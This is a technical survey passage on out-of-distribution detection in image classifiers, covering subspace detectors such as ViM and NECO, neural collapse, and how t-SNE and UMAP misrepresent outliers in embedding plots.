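- **Variety of the training data.** Varied photographs give a network reason to keep features of the setting. On single-domain data, supervised contrastive networks did worse than cross-entropy ones on out-of-domain images on average, although they also started from different weights.
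- **Layer.** A late layer can collapse while an earlier one still records where an input came from.
- **Scoring rule.** A softmax score can ignore the empty space around a class, and a Mahalanobis distance can recover a small difference that a nearest-neighbour distance misses.

None of these studies varied all four conditions together with compactness. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, could do so with 30 networks. It would use two datasets with equal numbers of classes and images, one single-domain and one varied. On each dataset, researchers would train the same architecture from the same starting weights for the same number of updates, with five runs at each of three center-loss penalty strengths. They would then score the same near and far outliers from an early and a late layer, using Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance on raw and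 unit-length embeddings. Counting corrected and spoiled pairs would show where any change in AUROC came from, and linear probes trained on some of the outliers would show whether the embeddings still contained the signal.

If tighter classes help separate outliers from the other data, the AUROC should rise with the penalty under most scores and on both datasets. If training with labels removes the information needed to detect outliers, the AUROC for far outliers should fall most on the single-domain data, and the linear probes should also get worse. If the scale and spread of the embeddings determine the result, the linear probes' performance should hardly change, while the effect of the penalty should differ between scores and shrink once all embeddings have the same length.

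## Detecting outliers in a linear projection

An outlier can differ from the training data in the class subspace, in the residual directions, or in both. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses only the class subspace, whereas Yang and colleagues worry that training with class labels removes the signal in the residual directions. Janiak and colleagues tested single eigenvectors and got different results for different models. Some detectors choose in advance which directions to use, by projecting embeddings onto a few directions and scoring either the part the projection keeps or the part it discards.

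### Fitting a subspace to ID data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ from every training embedding.
2. Compute the total covariance matrix, and sort its eigenvectors by the variance along them.
3. Keep the d eigenvectors with the most variance, and make them the columns of a matrix P. They span the principal subspace.
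4. For a new embedding z, compute the d coordinates Pᵀ(z − μ).

The point of the subspace closest to z is μ + PPᵀ(z − μ), which is the orthogonal projection of z. The rest of z, called the residual, is at right angles to the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖z − μ‖² = ‖Pᵀ(z − μ)‖² + ‖residual‖²

Suppose ID embeddings have mean 0 and variances of 9, 4 and 0.01 along three axes. With d = 2, PCA keeps the first two axes. It projects the embedding (3, 4, 12) to (3, 4), leaving a residual of length 12. The embedding's squared distance from the mean is the squared length of its projection plus the squared length of its residual: 13² = 5² + 12².

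The first three steps use only training embeddings, so outliers don't influence the subspace. These steps don't use class labels either, so the principal subspace may differ from the class subspace. The two subspaces nearly coincide in a strongly collapsed network, where most of the variance is between classes. But if brightness varies more than the class means do, PCA keeps brightness and may discard a difference between classes.

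### ViM: the length of the residual

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, turned the residual into the output of an extra, imaginary class. They measure embeddings from the point o = −W⁺b instead of the mean, because the logits then need no bias term, and fit P to the training embeddings from there. The residual has length

r = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(z − o)‖

A constant α puts this length on the same scale as the logits. It is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. The detection score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

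ViM score = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σ over k of exp(logit k)]

If the average largest logit is 6 and the average residual length is 3, then α = 2. An image with logits of 6 and 0 and a residual length of 3 scores 0.50. An outlier with the same logits but a residual length of 5 scores 0.98. This score ranks inputs in the same order as α times the residual length minus the energy score, so ViM combines evidence from the residual and the logits.

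The two kinds of evidence help detect different outliers. The next table gives AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a principal subspace of 1,000 dimensions. The average also covers OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because detectors miss them.

| Detection score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (logits only) | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
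| Residual length only | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

Residuals averaged 8.16 in length for Textures and 4.65 for the plants and animals of iNaturalist, the shortest of the four sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that ViM helps less when outliers have short residuals. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM's average AUROC was 0.962, barely above the 0.960 for Mahalanobis distance.

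But the ViT result is weak evidence about the class subspace. The subspace used for that result had 512 of the 768 dimensions, and the means of a thousand classes can differ along all 768. The discarded directions had low variance, but they may still have separated some classes.

### NECO: the share inside the subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole embedding h:

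NECO score = ‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

A low share marks an outlier. If h = (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the share of its length in the subspace is 3/5 = 0.6 and the residual, the length outside it, is 4. Shrinking h tenfold to (0.3, 0.4) leaves the share at 0.6 but cuts the residual to 0.4. A short embedding can therefore get a normal residual score even if it is an outlier, and the same can happen with Mahalanobis distance. The share avoids that problem but, like scaling to unit length, discards any evidence in the length. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues restore some of that evidence by multiplying the share by the largest logit.

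Ben Ammar and colleagues base the method on their observation that, in a ResNet-18 and a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the mean embedding of the outliers became nearly perpendicular to each class mean during training. They prove that if it is exactly perpendicular and the classes have collapsed, the mean of the outliers has a share of 0 in a suitable subspace, while every ID embedding has a positive share. As they acknowledge, this result concerns only the mean, and individual outliers can have a larger share.

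These are the AUROC values for ResNet-18 networks:

| ID data | Outliers | Top-class probability | Residual length | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.851 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.460 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.861 | 0.886 |

On the CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images usually had shorter residuals than ID images, so the residual score did worse than chance. The CIFAR-10 images having shorter embeddings overall could explain this, since the share did much better. But the plain top-class probability was the best of the four scores on these images. NECO's clearest advantage was on house numbers, which are far outliers.

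### Where the outliers lie

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, outlier embeddings lay mostly inside the ID subspace, which contradicts the idea that outliers leave it. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured embeddings from the overall mean and found that near outliers had 95.3% of their length inside the subspace, far outliers 94.9%, and training images 98.1%. The residuals, which are the parts outside the subspace, had average lengths of 1.24, 1.37 and 0.96 respectively, so outliers extended a little farther out of the subspace than training images did. How well a detector can use that difference depends on how much the residuals vary from image to image.

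Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the value of the residual by replacing each embedding with its projection, which removes the residual, and then computing the usual scores. On VGG-13, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, which suggests that the discarded directions contributed mostly noise. On fine-tuned ViTs, some of the leading scores used the residual, so discarding it would remove useful evidence.

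They link the contrast to neural collapse, which was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the ViTs. Pretraining could also explain it, because only the ViTs were pretrained. For VGG-13, projecting all embeddings onto a single subspace improved one prototype-based score, but projecting each embedding onto a subspace fitted to its predicted class made that score significantly worse.

### Training outliers into unused directions

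In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) train the network to put outliers outside the class directions, rather than relying on them to land there. This training requires examples of outliers. For the CIFAR networks, they used 300,000 images from a large web collection as the examples and took the test outliers from other datasets.

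Their separation loss is the average absolute cosine between an outlier's embedding z and the C weight vectors of the head:

separation loss = (1/C) Σ over k of |cos(z, w_k)|

The loss is 0 when z is at right angles to every weight vector. The logits then equal the biases, whatever the length of z. A clustering loss also pulls each in-distribution embedding towards the weight vector of its own class. Both losses are added to outlier exposure, an older method that trains the network to give example outliers equal probabilities for all classes.

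The table shows averages over five outlier sets for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. FPR95 has its usual definition, and every version used the same example outliers.

| Training losses, besides cross-entropy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 37.8% | 0.922 |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 39.9% | 0.912 |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 33.3% | 0.934 |
| All three | 29.5% | 0.940 |

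Clustering by itself made detection slightly worse, but it helped once the separation loss had moved the outliers elsewhere. The benefit also depended on having spare dimensions. In a narrower network with 64 features, where the weight vectors of 100 classes can fill the whole space, the complete method lowered FPR95 only from 46.4% to 44.3%, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

Wu and colleagues detect outliers by adding the top-class probability to the average absolute cosine. The same training may not help distance rules. In Abrahao's re-implementation on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on near outliers was 0.938 with the top-class probability but 0.144 with nearest neighbours, because the outliers usually lay closer to the training data than new in-distribution images did.

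Abrahao attributes this to a loss of variation in distance, because if all ID embeddings have the same length, an outlier at right angles to them is equally far from each. But equal distances can be large. If ID embeddings cluster within 0.1 of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an outlier at (0, 0, 1) is about 1.4 from both clusters, and a nearest-neighbour rule flags it easily. The theorem therefore cannot explain an AUROC below 0.5 without further assumptions about how widely the ID embeddings are spread, as Abrahao partly concedes.

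### Removing nuisance directions

Directions with high variance can also interfere with detection. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They used photographs with such artefacts as outliers. These photographs would count as ID under the OpenOOD definition because they still show lesions of the known classes, but purple ink lowered classification accuracy by 20 percentage points.

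An artefact counts as similar if its average colour is close to that of the lesions. Red ink is similar, while green, purple and black ink are dissimilar. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.770 on similar ink and 0.636 on dissimilar ink, although one might expect dissimilar ink to be easier to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

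Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, so the ink figures are uncertain even though they are averages over 25 networks. Two controlled tests support the effect. Recolouring the charts in the photographs from lesion-like colours to black made the charts harder to detect. In chest X-rays, networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts detected bright squares better than dark ones, but networks trained on images with darkened hearts detected dark squares better.

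Across the ink and chart tests, detectors based on features scored 7.1 percentage points higher in AUROC on similar artefacts than on dissimilar ones, but detectors based on the network's outputs scored only 1.5 points higher. To find out why, Anthony and colleagues applied PCA to the training embeddings and measured how well each component separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Components with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Mahalanobis distance gives these components little weight, so it may miss a large change in colour.

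They then removed the k components most sensitive to colour. If these are the columns of U, each embedding z becomes (I − UUᵀ)z. The researchers chose the components using colour charts and tested the result on ink:

| Components removed | AUROC, similar ink | AUROC, dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.594 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0.470 |

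Removing five components nearly closed the gap. Their low weight alone cannot explain the gap, since removing them reduces that weight to zero. Removing a component helps if it adds more to the scores of ID images than to those of outliers. For example, if it adds 1 to the average ID score and 0.2 to the average outlier score, removing it raises the outlier average by 0.8 relative to the ID average. A component can also add random variation that hides differences in other components.

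The sharp drop in performance between removing five components and removing ten suggests that the second five helped to separate inked photographs from clean ones, as well as responding to colour. The remedy also failed for some detectors. With XOOD-M, another feature-based score, removing five components lowered the AUROC on similar ink from 0.808 to 0.685. Choosing which components to remove also requires labelled examples of artefacts, which are not available when a detector is fitted only to ID data.

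### What a linear projection guarantees

A plot of two or three coordinates from a linear projection has a simple relation to the full space. For any two embeddings z and z′, and a matrix P whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1,

‖z − z′‖² = ‖Pᵀ(z − z′)‖² + (distance in the discarded directions)²

The last term cannot be negative, so projection never increases distances. If every outlier in the plot is at least 3 units from every training point, the same is true in the full space. But points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. For example, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 12) coincide in a plot of the first two axes but are 12 units apart.

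The guarantee requires perpendicular axes on a common scale. With ten collapsed classes, two class weight vectors are 96 degrees apart, so using coordinates along them can stretch distances by up to 5%. Rescaling the axes separately to fill a figure can distort distances much more.

Ben Ammar and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 embeddings from a ViT along the first two principal components of the ID data. The classes formed separate clusters, and textures, house numbers and ImageNet-O images lay around the origin. Any gap in the plot between these outliers and a cluster also exists in the full embedding space. But the means of ten equally spaced classes span nine dimensions, so an outlier at the origin of this plot could still be close to a class mean in the other seven. The plot alone therefore does not show that only a small share of the outliers' length lies in the whole principal subspace.

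Wu and colleagues drew similar views of two CIFAR-10 classes, with house numbers as outliers. In a two-dimensional plot along the two classes' weight vectors, the outliers moved away from the ID points after outlier exposure. A third axis showed that they had stayed almost in the same plane. After training with the separation loss, they extended along the third axis instead.

That third axis was the main direction of the outliers' embeddings. Plotting along it is a reasonable way to show where training had moved them, but finding it requires data that a detector would not have in advance. The cosines are better evidence that the method worked, because they compare the outliers only with the network's weights. The average cosine between a test outlier and the weight vector of its predicted class fell from 0.47 in an ordinary network to almost 0 with the method.

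Choosing an axis to separate the groups is riskier still. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, any two groups totalling up to 2,049 points have an axis that separates them perfectly, barring exact coincidences such as three points on a line. Even two random halves of an ID dataset of that size would show a gap along such an axis. Testing the axis on new outliers can show whether the gap is an accident of the sample. If the gap persists, the embedding contains a usable signal, as a successful linear probe would also show. A detector fitted only to ID data cannot find that axis, so the gap is not evidence that the detector would flag the outliers.

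## How t-SNE and UMAP draw outliers

t-SNE and UMAP arrange points in the plane so that each lies near its neighbours from the full space, but largely discard how far away those neighbours were. An isolated outlier can therefore appear beside or inside a cluster of ordinary data, and outliers that resemble one another may form their own cluster. Unlike a linear projection onto perpendicular axes, these methods do not guarantee that a gap in the plot is also a gap in the full space.

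### How t-SNE arranges points

The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It gives each of n data points x_i a position y_i in the plane:

1. Turn distances into neighbour probabilities. The probability that point i picks point j as its neighbour is p_j|i = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2σ_i²) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/2σ_i²).
2. Combine the two directions into one value per pair, p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j)/(2n). These values add up to 1.
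3. Compute a similarity for each pair in the plane, q_ij, which is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²) and also adds up to 1.
4. Move the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij), which is zero only if the two sets of values agree.

t-SNE gives each point its own bandwidth σ_i. It searches for the value at which the probabilities p_j|i have a chosen perplexity, defined as 2 to the power of their entropy in bits. Thirty equally likely neighbours have a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. Users typically set it between 5 and 50. Points in sparse regions get a larger bandwidth than points in dense ones, so that both have the same effective number of neighbours.

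The plane has too little room for high-dimensional neighbourhoods. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart, but in a plane only three can. Step 3 therefore uses a heavy-tailed similarity, one that falls slowly with distance. A Gaussian similarity, exp(−d²), would fall to a hundredth of its maximum when two map points are 2.1 apart, while 1/(1 + d²) falls that far only at a distance of about 10. The slower fall lets moderately dissimilar points spread out and opens gaps between clusters, so the width of a gap depends partly on the formula.

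The method puts more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping distant points apart, because the divergence penalises errors of the first kind more. A pair with p_ij = 0.1 and q_ij = 0.01, neighbours drawn too far apart, adds 0.23 to the divergence. A pair with the values reversed, distant points drawn too close together, adds −0.02. This second error is penalised only because the q_ij must add up to 1, so too much similarity for one pair leaves less for the others.

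In each step, point i moves in proportion to

Σ over j of (p_ij − q_ij)(y_j − y_i)/(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

Two points attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel if it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4 during the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This "early exaggeration" strengthens the attraction, so clusters contract and can move past one another before the map settles.

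### Where the distance goes

Suppose a point has a bandwidth of 1 and only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4. Their weights are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−2) = 0.14, and dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. If the point moves away until the squared distances are 101 and 104, its nearest-neighbour distance rises from 1 to about 10. Both weights shrink by the same factor, exp(−50), which cancels in the division, so the point's own probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The perplexity is therefore also unchanged, and the search returns the same bandwidth.

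The other points' probabilities of choosing the distant point do fall to almost zero, but step 2 limits the effect. Van der Maaten and Hinton noticed that if they computed p_ij from a single Gaussian for all pairs, an outlier would have tiny values with every other point, and its position in the map would hardly affect the divergence. Combining the two directions prevents this, because an outlier's own probabilities always add up to 1. However remote the outlier is, its p_ij values therefore total at least 1/(2n), which is half the average total for a point.

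### How UMAP arranges points

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but in practice it builds a weighted graph and then draws it:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each point i, and let ρ_i be the distance to the closest.
2. Give the link from i to each neighbour j the weight w_i→j = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i)/σ_i), where d_ij is their distance. Choose σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.
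3. Merge the two directions into one weight, w_i→j + w_j→i − w_i→j · w_j→i.
4. Place the points in the plane, pulling linked points together and pushing each point away from others chosen at random.

The last step reduces a cross-entropy between the graph's weights and similarities in the plane, which again have a heavy tail.

Subtracting ρ_i gives the closest neighbour a weight of exactly 1, whatever its distance. McInnes and colleagues included this rule because they assume the data lie on a surface with no isolated points. If k = 3, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and so do neighbours at distances 101, 102 and 103.

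An outlier's link to its nearest neighbour keeps its full weight of 1 when UMAP merges the links in the two directions. The neighbour, an ordinary point, has many other points closer to it than the outlier, so it has no link back, and the merged weight is 1 + 0 − 1 · 0 = 1. The outlier is therefore linked to one ordinary point as strongly as any two points in the graph can be.

### Different data, same map

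In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove that readers can infer little about distances from a t-SNE map. Their results concern stationary maps, in which the forces on each point cancel. Every map that t-SNE can converge to is stationary.

Their first theorem concerns cluster strength, which they measure with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the closest other cluster. An average score near 1 over all points means well-separated clusters, and 0 means no separation. For any dataset with a positive average score, there is another with the same stationary maps and an average score as close to 0 as one likes.

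The proof extends the cancellation in the earlier example from one point to all of them. Adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Moving each point √(C/2) along a new axis of its own always adds this constant, because each pair gains C/2 + C/2. Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 10 between them, for a silhouette score of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances makes them 10,001 and 10,100, so the distances become 100.0 and 100.5 and the score falls to 0.005. The probabilities are still the same, so the same random start leads to the same map.

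Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor preserved the order of the distances, so every cell kept its nearest neighbours. A t-SNE map can therefore show correctly which cells are near each other without showing whether the clusters are far apart.

The exact construction may need as many as n − 1 dimensions for n points, so an embedding with 2,048 features is always enough for up to 2,049 points, but may not be for more. Random noise has nearly the same effect, however, because independent noise in many dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance. The invariance can be useful when the data has such noise. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but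 the map still showed two clusters.

A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which nearly identical data produce different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from n points, there are datasets that produce them and whose corresponding distances agree to within any chosen tolerance. They can be made from any two datasets that produce the maps, by shrinking both and adding a constant to their squared distances until every distance is almost exactly 1. Neither operation changes the maps. In a demonstration with 200 points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced very different maps. This instability affects data whose points are all nearly equally far apart, because tiny differences then determine which points are neighbours. A nearest-neighbour list would be just as unstable.

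### How far out an outlier can appear

Bergam and colleagues define an outlier number based on the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others. The outlier number is the strip's width divided by the diameter of the other points, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. They prove that no stationary t-SNE map has an outlier number above 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. This holds for any data, even if the outlier is a million diameters away in the original space.

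The proof compares the forces on the outlier. Its p_ij values, which determine the attraction, total at least 0.5/n. Its q_ij values, which determine the repulsion, become small when it is far out. For example, if the other map points are at most 10 apart and the outlier is 40 from the closest of them, its q_ij values total at most about 0.063/n in a large map. Attraction is then much stronger than repulsion, so the outlier moves inwards and the map is not stationary. Bergam and colleagues calculate the distance beyond which this must happen.

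A point three diameters away would still be obvious in a plot, so the theorem alone does not explain why outliers disappear. In the experiments, t-SNE placed outliers much closer to the other points than the bound requires. Their outlier numbers rarely exceeded 0.2, and some were 0 because the outliers landed among the other points.

One experiment used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, each described by 30 features. In the full space, a flat boundary could separate each fraud from all the ordinary transactions. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. However, the data used to choose PCA's axes included the frauds, an advantage that a detector fitted only to ID data would lack. Extreme outliers can also dominate PCA's axes. When Bergam and colleagues added up to 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot,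 while t-SNE drew them as part of the clusters.

### One point that destroys two clusters

A single added point can distort a t-SNE plot more than many distant ones. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

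In high dimensions, a point added midway between two clusters can be closer to their members than those members are to each other. With 2,000 features of variance 1, the squared distance between two points from the same Gaussian is about 4,000, but from each point to the centre of its cluster it is only about 2,000. If the two centres are 20 apart, the squared distance from the midpoint to every point is about 2,100. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost all the others, and t-SNE assigns it much of the probability that would otherwise go to members of their own cluster. At a perplexity of 1, it gets all of it. For that setting, Bergam and colleagues prove that adding a central point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one in which all points are equally far apart.

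They found a similar contrast in language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points near the centre halved the map's silhouette score, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters, presumably because those outliers were almost never among the articles' neighbours.

The attack relies on clusters that are spread out in many directions. In a strongly collapsed classifier, each embedding is much closer to others of its class than to the overall mean, so a point at the mean would not be its nearest neighbour.

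### UMAP and isolated outliers

In *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues applied UMAP to two-dimensional data with two clusters and two obvious outliers. A second version of the data also had scattered noise points. With k = 15, UMAP moved the outliers and the noise into the clusters, where they were no longer recognisable. Reducing the number of dimensions cannot explain this loss, because the data had two dimensions before and after. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that linking each point to its nearest neighbour may make it impossible in general for UMAP to preserve outliers, and they propose running an outlier detector first.

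They recommend UMAP for finding clusters, and their results are strong. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN recovered none of the ten classes of handwritten digits from the raw pixels. After UMAP, its clusters' agreement with the true classes was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But UMAP's tendency to sharpen clusters can also create false gaps, as when it separated two clusters that were joined by a thin bridge of points.

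Bergam and colleagues also tested UMAP, which tended to put distant outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edge. A single central point changed the clusters less in UMAP than in t-SNE, though several such points could still change UMAP's clusters considerably.

### Why similar outliers can form a cluster

UMAP's weights behave differently if an outlier has companions. Suppose a few outliers are all 1 unit from one another and about 100 units from the ordinary data, and k = 15. Each outlier's weights must add up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9. Its companions are all at the smallest distance, so each gets a weight of 1, and the ordinary points among its 15 neighbours share the rest:

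| Outliers in the group | Weight on companions | Weight on ordinary points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 | almost 0 |

With five outliers, the companions' weights already add up to more than 3.9, so the search makes σ_i as small as it can and the links to ordinary points vanish. Ordinary points don't link to the outliers because each ordinary point has 15 closer neighbours. The group becomes a separate piece of the graph, and repulsion can push it away from everything else. In real data the companions are not equally spaced, but the weights are similar as long as the group is small compared with its distance from the other points.

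In t-SNE, a group of similar outliers generally has to be larger than the perplexity to supply all the neighbours its members need. At a perplexity of 30, an outlier with only nine others like it can't reach the required effective number of neighbours within its group, so its bandwidth grows until ordinary points receive some of the probability. A group of fifty frauds might have been large enough, which suggests that many of them resembled ordinary transactions more than they resembled one another.

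A distance detector has no such requirement and can flag an outlier that resembles nothing else.

### When clusters do appear

Several theorems show that t-SNE preserves clusters under suitable conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the early-exaggeration stage can recover well-separated clusters. Their argument shows that each cluster shrinks, but Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, pointed out that it doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking into the same place. They therefore also tracked the centre of each cluster and proved that, with high probability, the centres stay apart. In the resulting map, any two points of a cluster are at most half as far from each other as either is from a point outside it.

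Their theorem has three conditions, in which γ sets how strict the first two are:

- **Round clusters.** Each cluster has a typical squared distance b. No two of its points are closer than b/(1 + γ) in squared distance, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within b.
- **Separation.** The squared distance between points of different clusters is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two values of b.
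- **Size.** With n points in k clusters, each cluster has at least a tenth of the average size n/k.

The separation can be small compared with the clusters' radius. For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the means need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the radius of a cluster is about d^(1/2). In 10,000 dimensions, the separation is about 10 and the radius about 100.

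The size condition excludes isolated outliers. If the ordinary transactions in the fraud experiment counted as one cluster and the frauds as another, the fraud cluster would need at least 253 members, but there were only 50 frauds. The theorem guarantees that suitable clusters in the data appear in the map, but not that clusters in the map exist in the data, so it is compatible with the results of Bergam and colleagues.

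The guarantee also applies to the map at the end of early exaggeration, not to the finished one. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, note that the proofs let the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to the number of points, whereas the usual factor is 12. In their own examples, the map changed considerably after early exaggeration. They also found that when a dataset has more than three points, all equally far apart, the map with the lowest possible divergence puts every point in the same place. With a fixed bandwidth, it does nearly the same for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A good picture may therefore depend on t-SNE stopping at a local minimum.

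In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) prove, assuming two conjectures, that data spread symmetrically around a centre have infinitely many different stationary maps, where the optimisation may stop. Some stationary maps contain clusters that the data lack. In their examples, a map with a lower divergence could show the clusters less accurately, so choosing the run with the lowest divergence is not a reliable safeguard.

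### Finding foreign images in X-ray collections

In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, Islam and Fleischer (2024) used UMAP to search medical datasets for errors. They computed embeddings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and inspected the small "satellite" clusters around the main ones. ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images, is supposed to contain only frontal views, but they found 92 side views through one satellite cluster. In CheXpert, a larger collection of chest X-rays, satellites contained 107 images with block-shaped artefacts, 88 with vertical artefacts and 19 that were pure noise.

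These outliers were visible because many images had the same fault. But most satellites in ChestX-ray14 held X-rays from a single patient rather than errors, so someone still had to look at the images. Islam and Fleischer's counts show that the method finds real errors, but they did not know how many faulty images the datasets contained, so they could not tell how many it misses.

To find rarer errors, they added 100 chest X-rays to 5,106 images labelled as fingers from MURA, a dataset of arm and shoulder X-rays. This gave any mislabelled chest X-rays a cluster to join. Two of the "finger" images joined it, and both were chest X-rays. Without the added X-rays, these two might well have ended up among the fingers. This technique works only if the user can guess what kind of foreign image to look for.

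The plots also depended on the choice of network. With networks trained to label chest X-rays, the images with vertical artefacts were scattered through the main cluster, and most satellites were no longer distinct. Changing the training loss did not help. These results fit Yang and colleagues' argument that training with labels on a narrow set of images suppresses features that aren't needed to tell the classes apart, although the plots do not show whether the embeddings had lost those features entirely.

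A comparison of projection methods shows why the plots cannot settle that question. Islam and Fleischer plotted the ImageNet network's embeddings of CheXpert with five methods. With PCA, t-SNE and two others, the images with vertical artefacts were scattered among ordinary X-rays, while UMAP separated most of them. All the plots used the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained the information needed to separate these images even when a plot did not show it.

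## Can a plot show how well a detector works?

Detectors that fail in very different ways can have the same AUROC. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outliers score above every ID image and the other 100 score below every ID image. The AUROC is 0.90. It is also about 0.90 if the scores of ID images and outliers follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 1.8 standard deviations apart. In the first case, the detector fails on a specific group of 100 images. A map that places all 100 in the truck cluster would suggest where to look for the cause, which the AUROC can't do.

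Plots of embeddings can thus suggest hypotheses. They can reveal subgroups within a class, show which classes outliers fall near, and expose labelling errors, such as the two chest X-rays that Islam and Fleischer found among images of fingers. Researchers disagree about whether a visible gap between outliers and training data is also evidence that a detector works well.

### Maps of the four losses

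Genç and colleagues drew t-SNE and UMAP maps for each of their four training losses, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Most far outliers (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes) landed away from the dense class clusters and did not gather around any one class. Near outliers, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, landed closer to the clusters, and some lay beside particular classes. Outliers close to the clusters were easier to see with UMAP than with t-SNE.

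The maps match the scores in one respect, since every loss had a higher AUROC on far outliers than on near ones. But the maps did not show how the losses rank, and Genç and colleagues acknowledge that their visual analysis "does not clearly indicate which objective should dominate the others".

On near outliers, triplet loss scored 0.01 higher than prototype loss. The standard deviations between runs were 0.002 and 0.004, so the difference is probably real. But it means only that one more pair in a hundred is in the right order, which nobody could see in a scatter plot of thousands of points. The gap between the best and worst losses on ImageNet-200 was about nine times as large and might be visible, but the researchers drew maps only for CIFAR-10.

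For three of the four losses, the maps also don't show the class probabilities that the detector used as its score. Those probabilities may not reflect the empty space around a class, so even a real gap would not guarantee detection.

### Texture images inside class clusters

In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) used t-SNE to plot embeddings of 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and, as outliers, 1,000 photographs of textures. The embeddings came from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At a perplexity of 100, t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. A viewer without labels would take these textures for ordinary members of those classes, although their membership was much less clear in the full embedding space.

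The researchers trace this to how t-SNE treats points that lie between groups. For an embedding x, they hold the rest of the map fixed and find the position f(x) that minimises t-SNE's loss. In a test with two overlapping Gaussian clusters, they moved x in a straight line from one centre to the other. Near the halfway point, moving x by 1% of the distance between the centres made f(x) jump from one cluster to the other.

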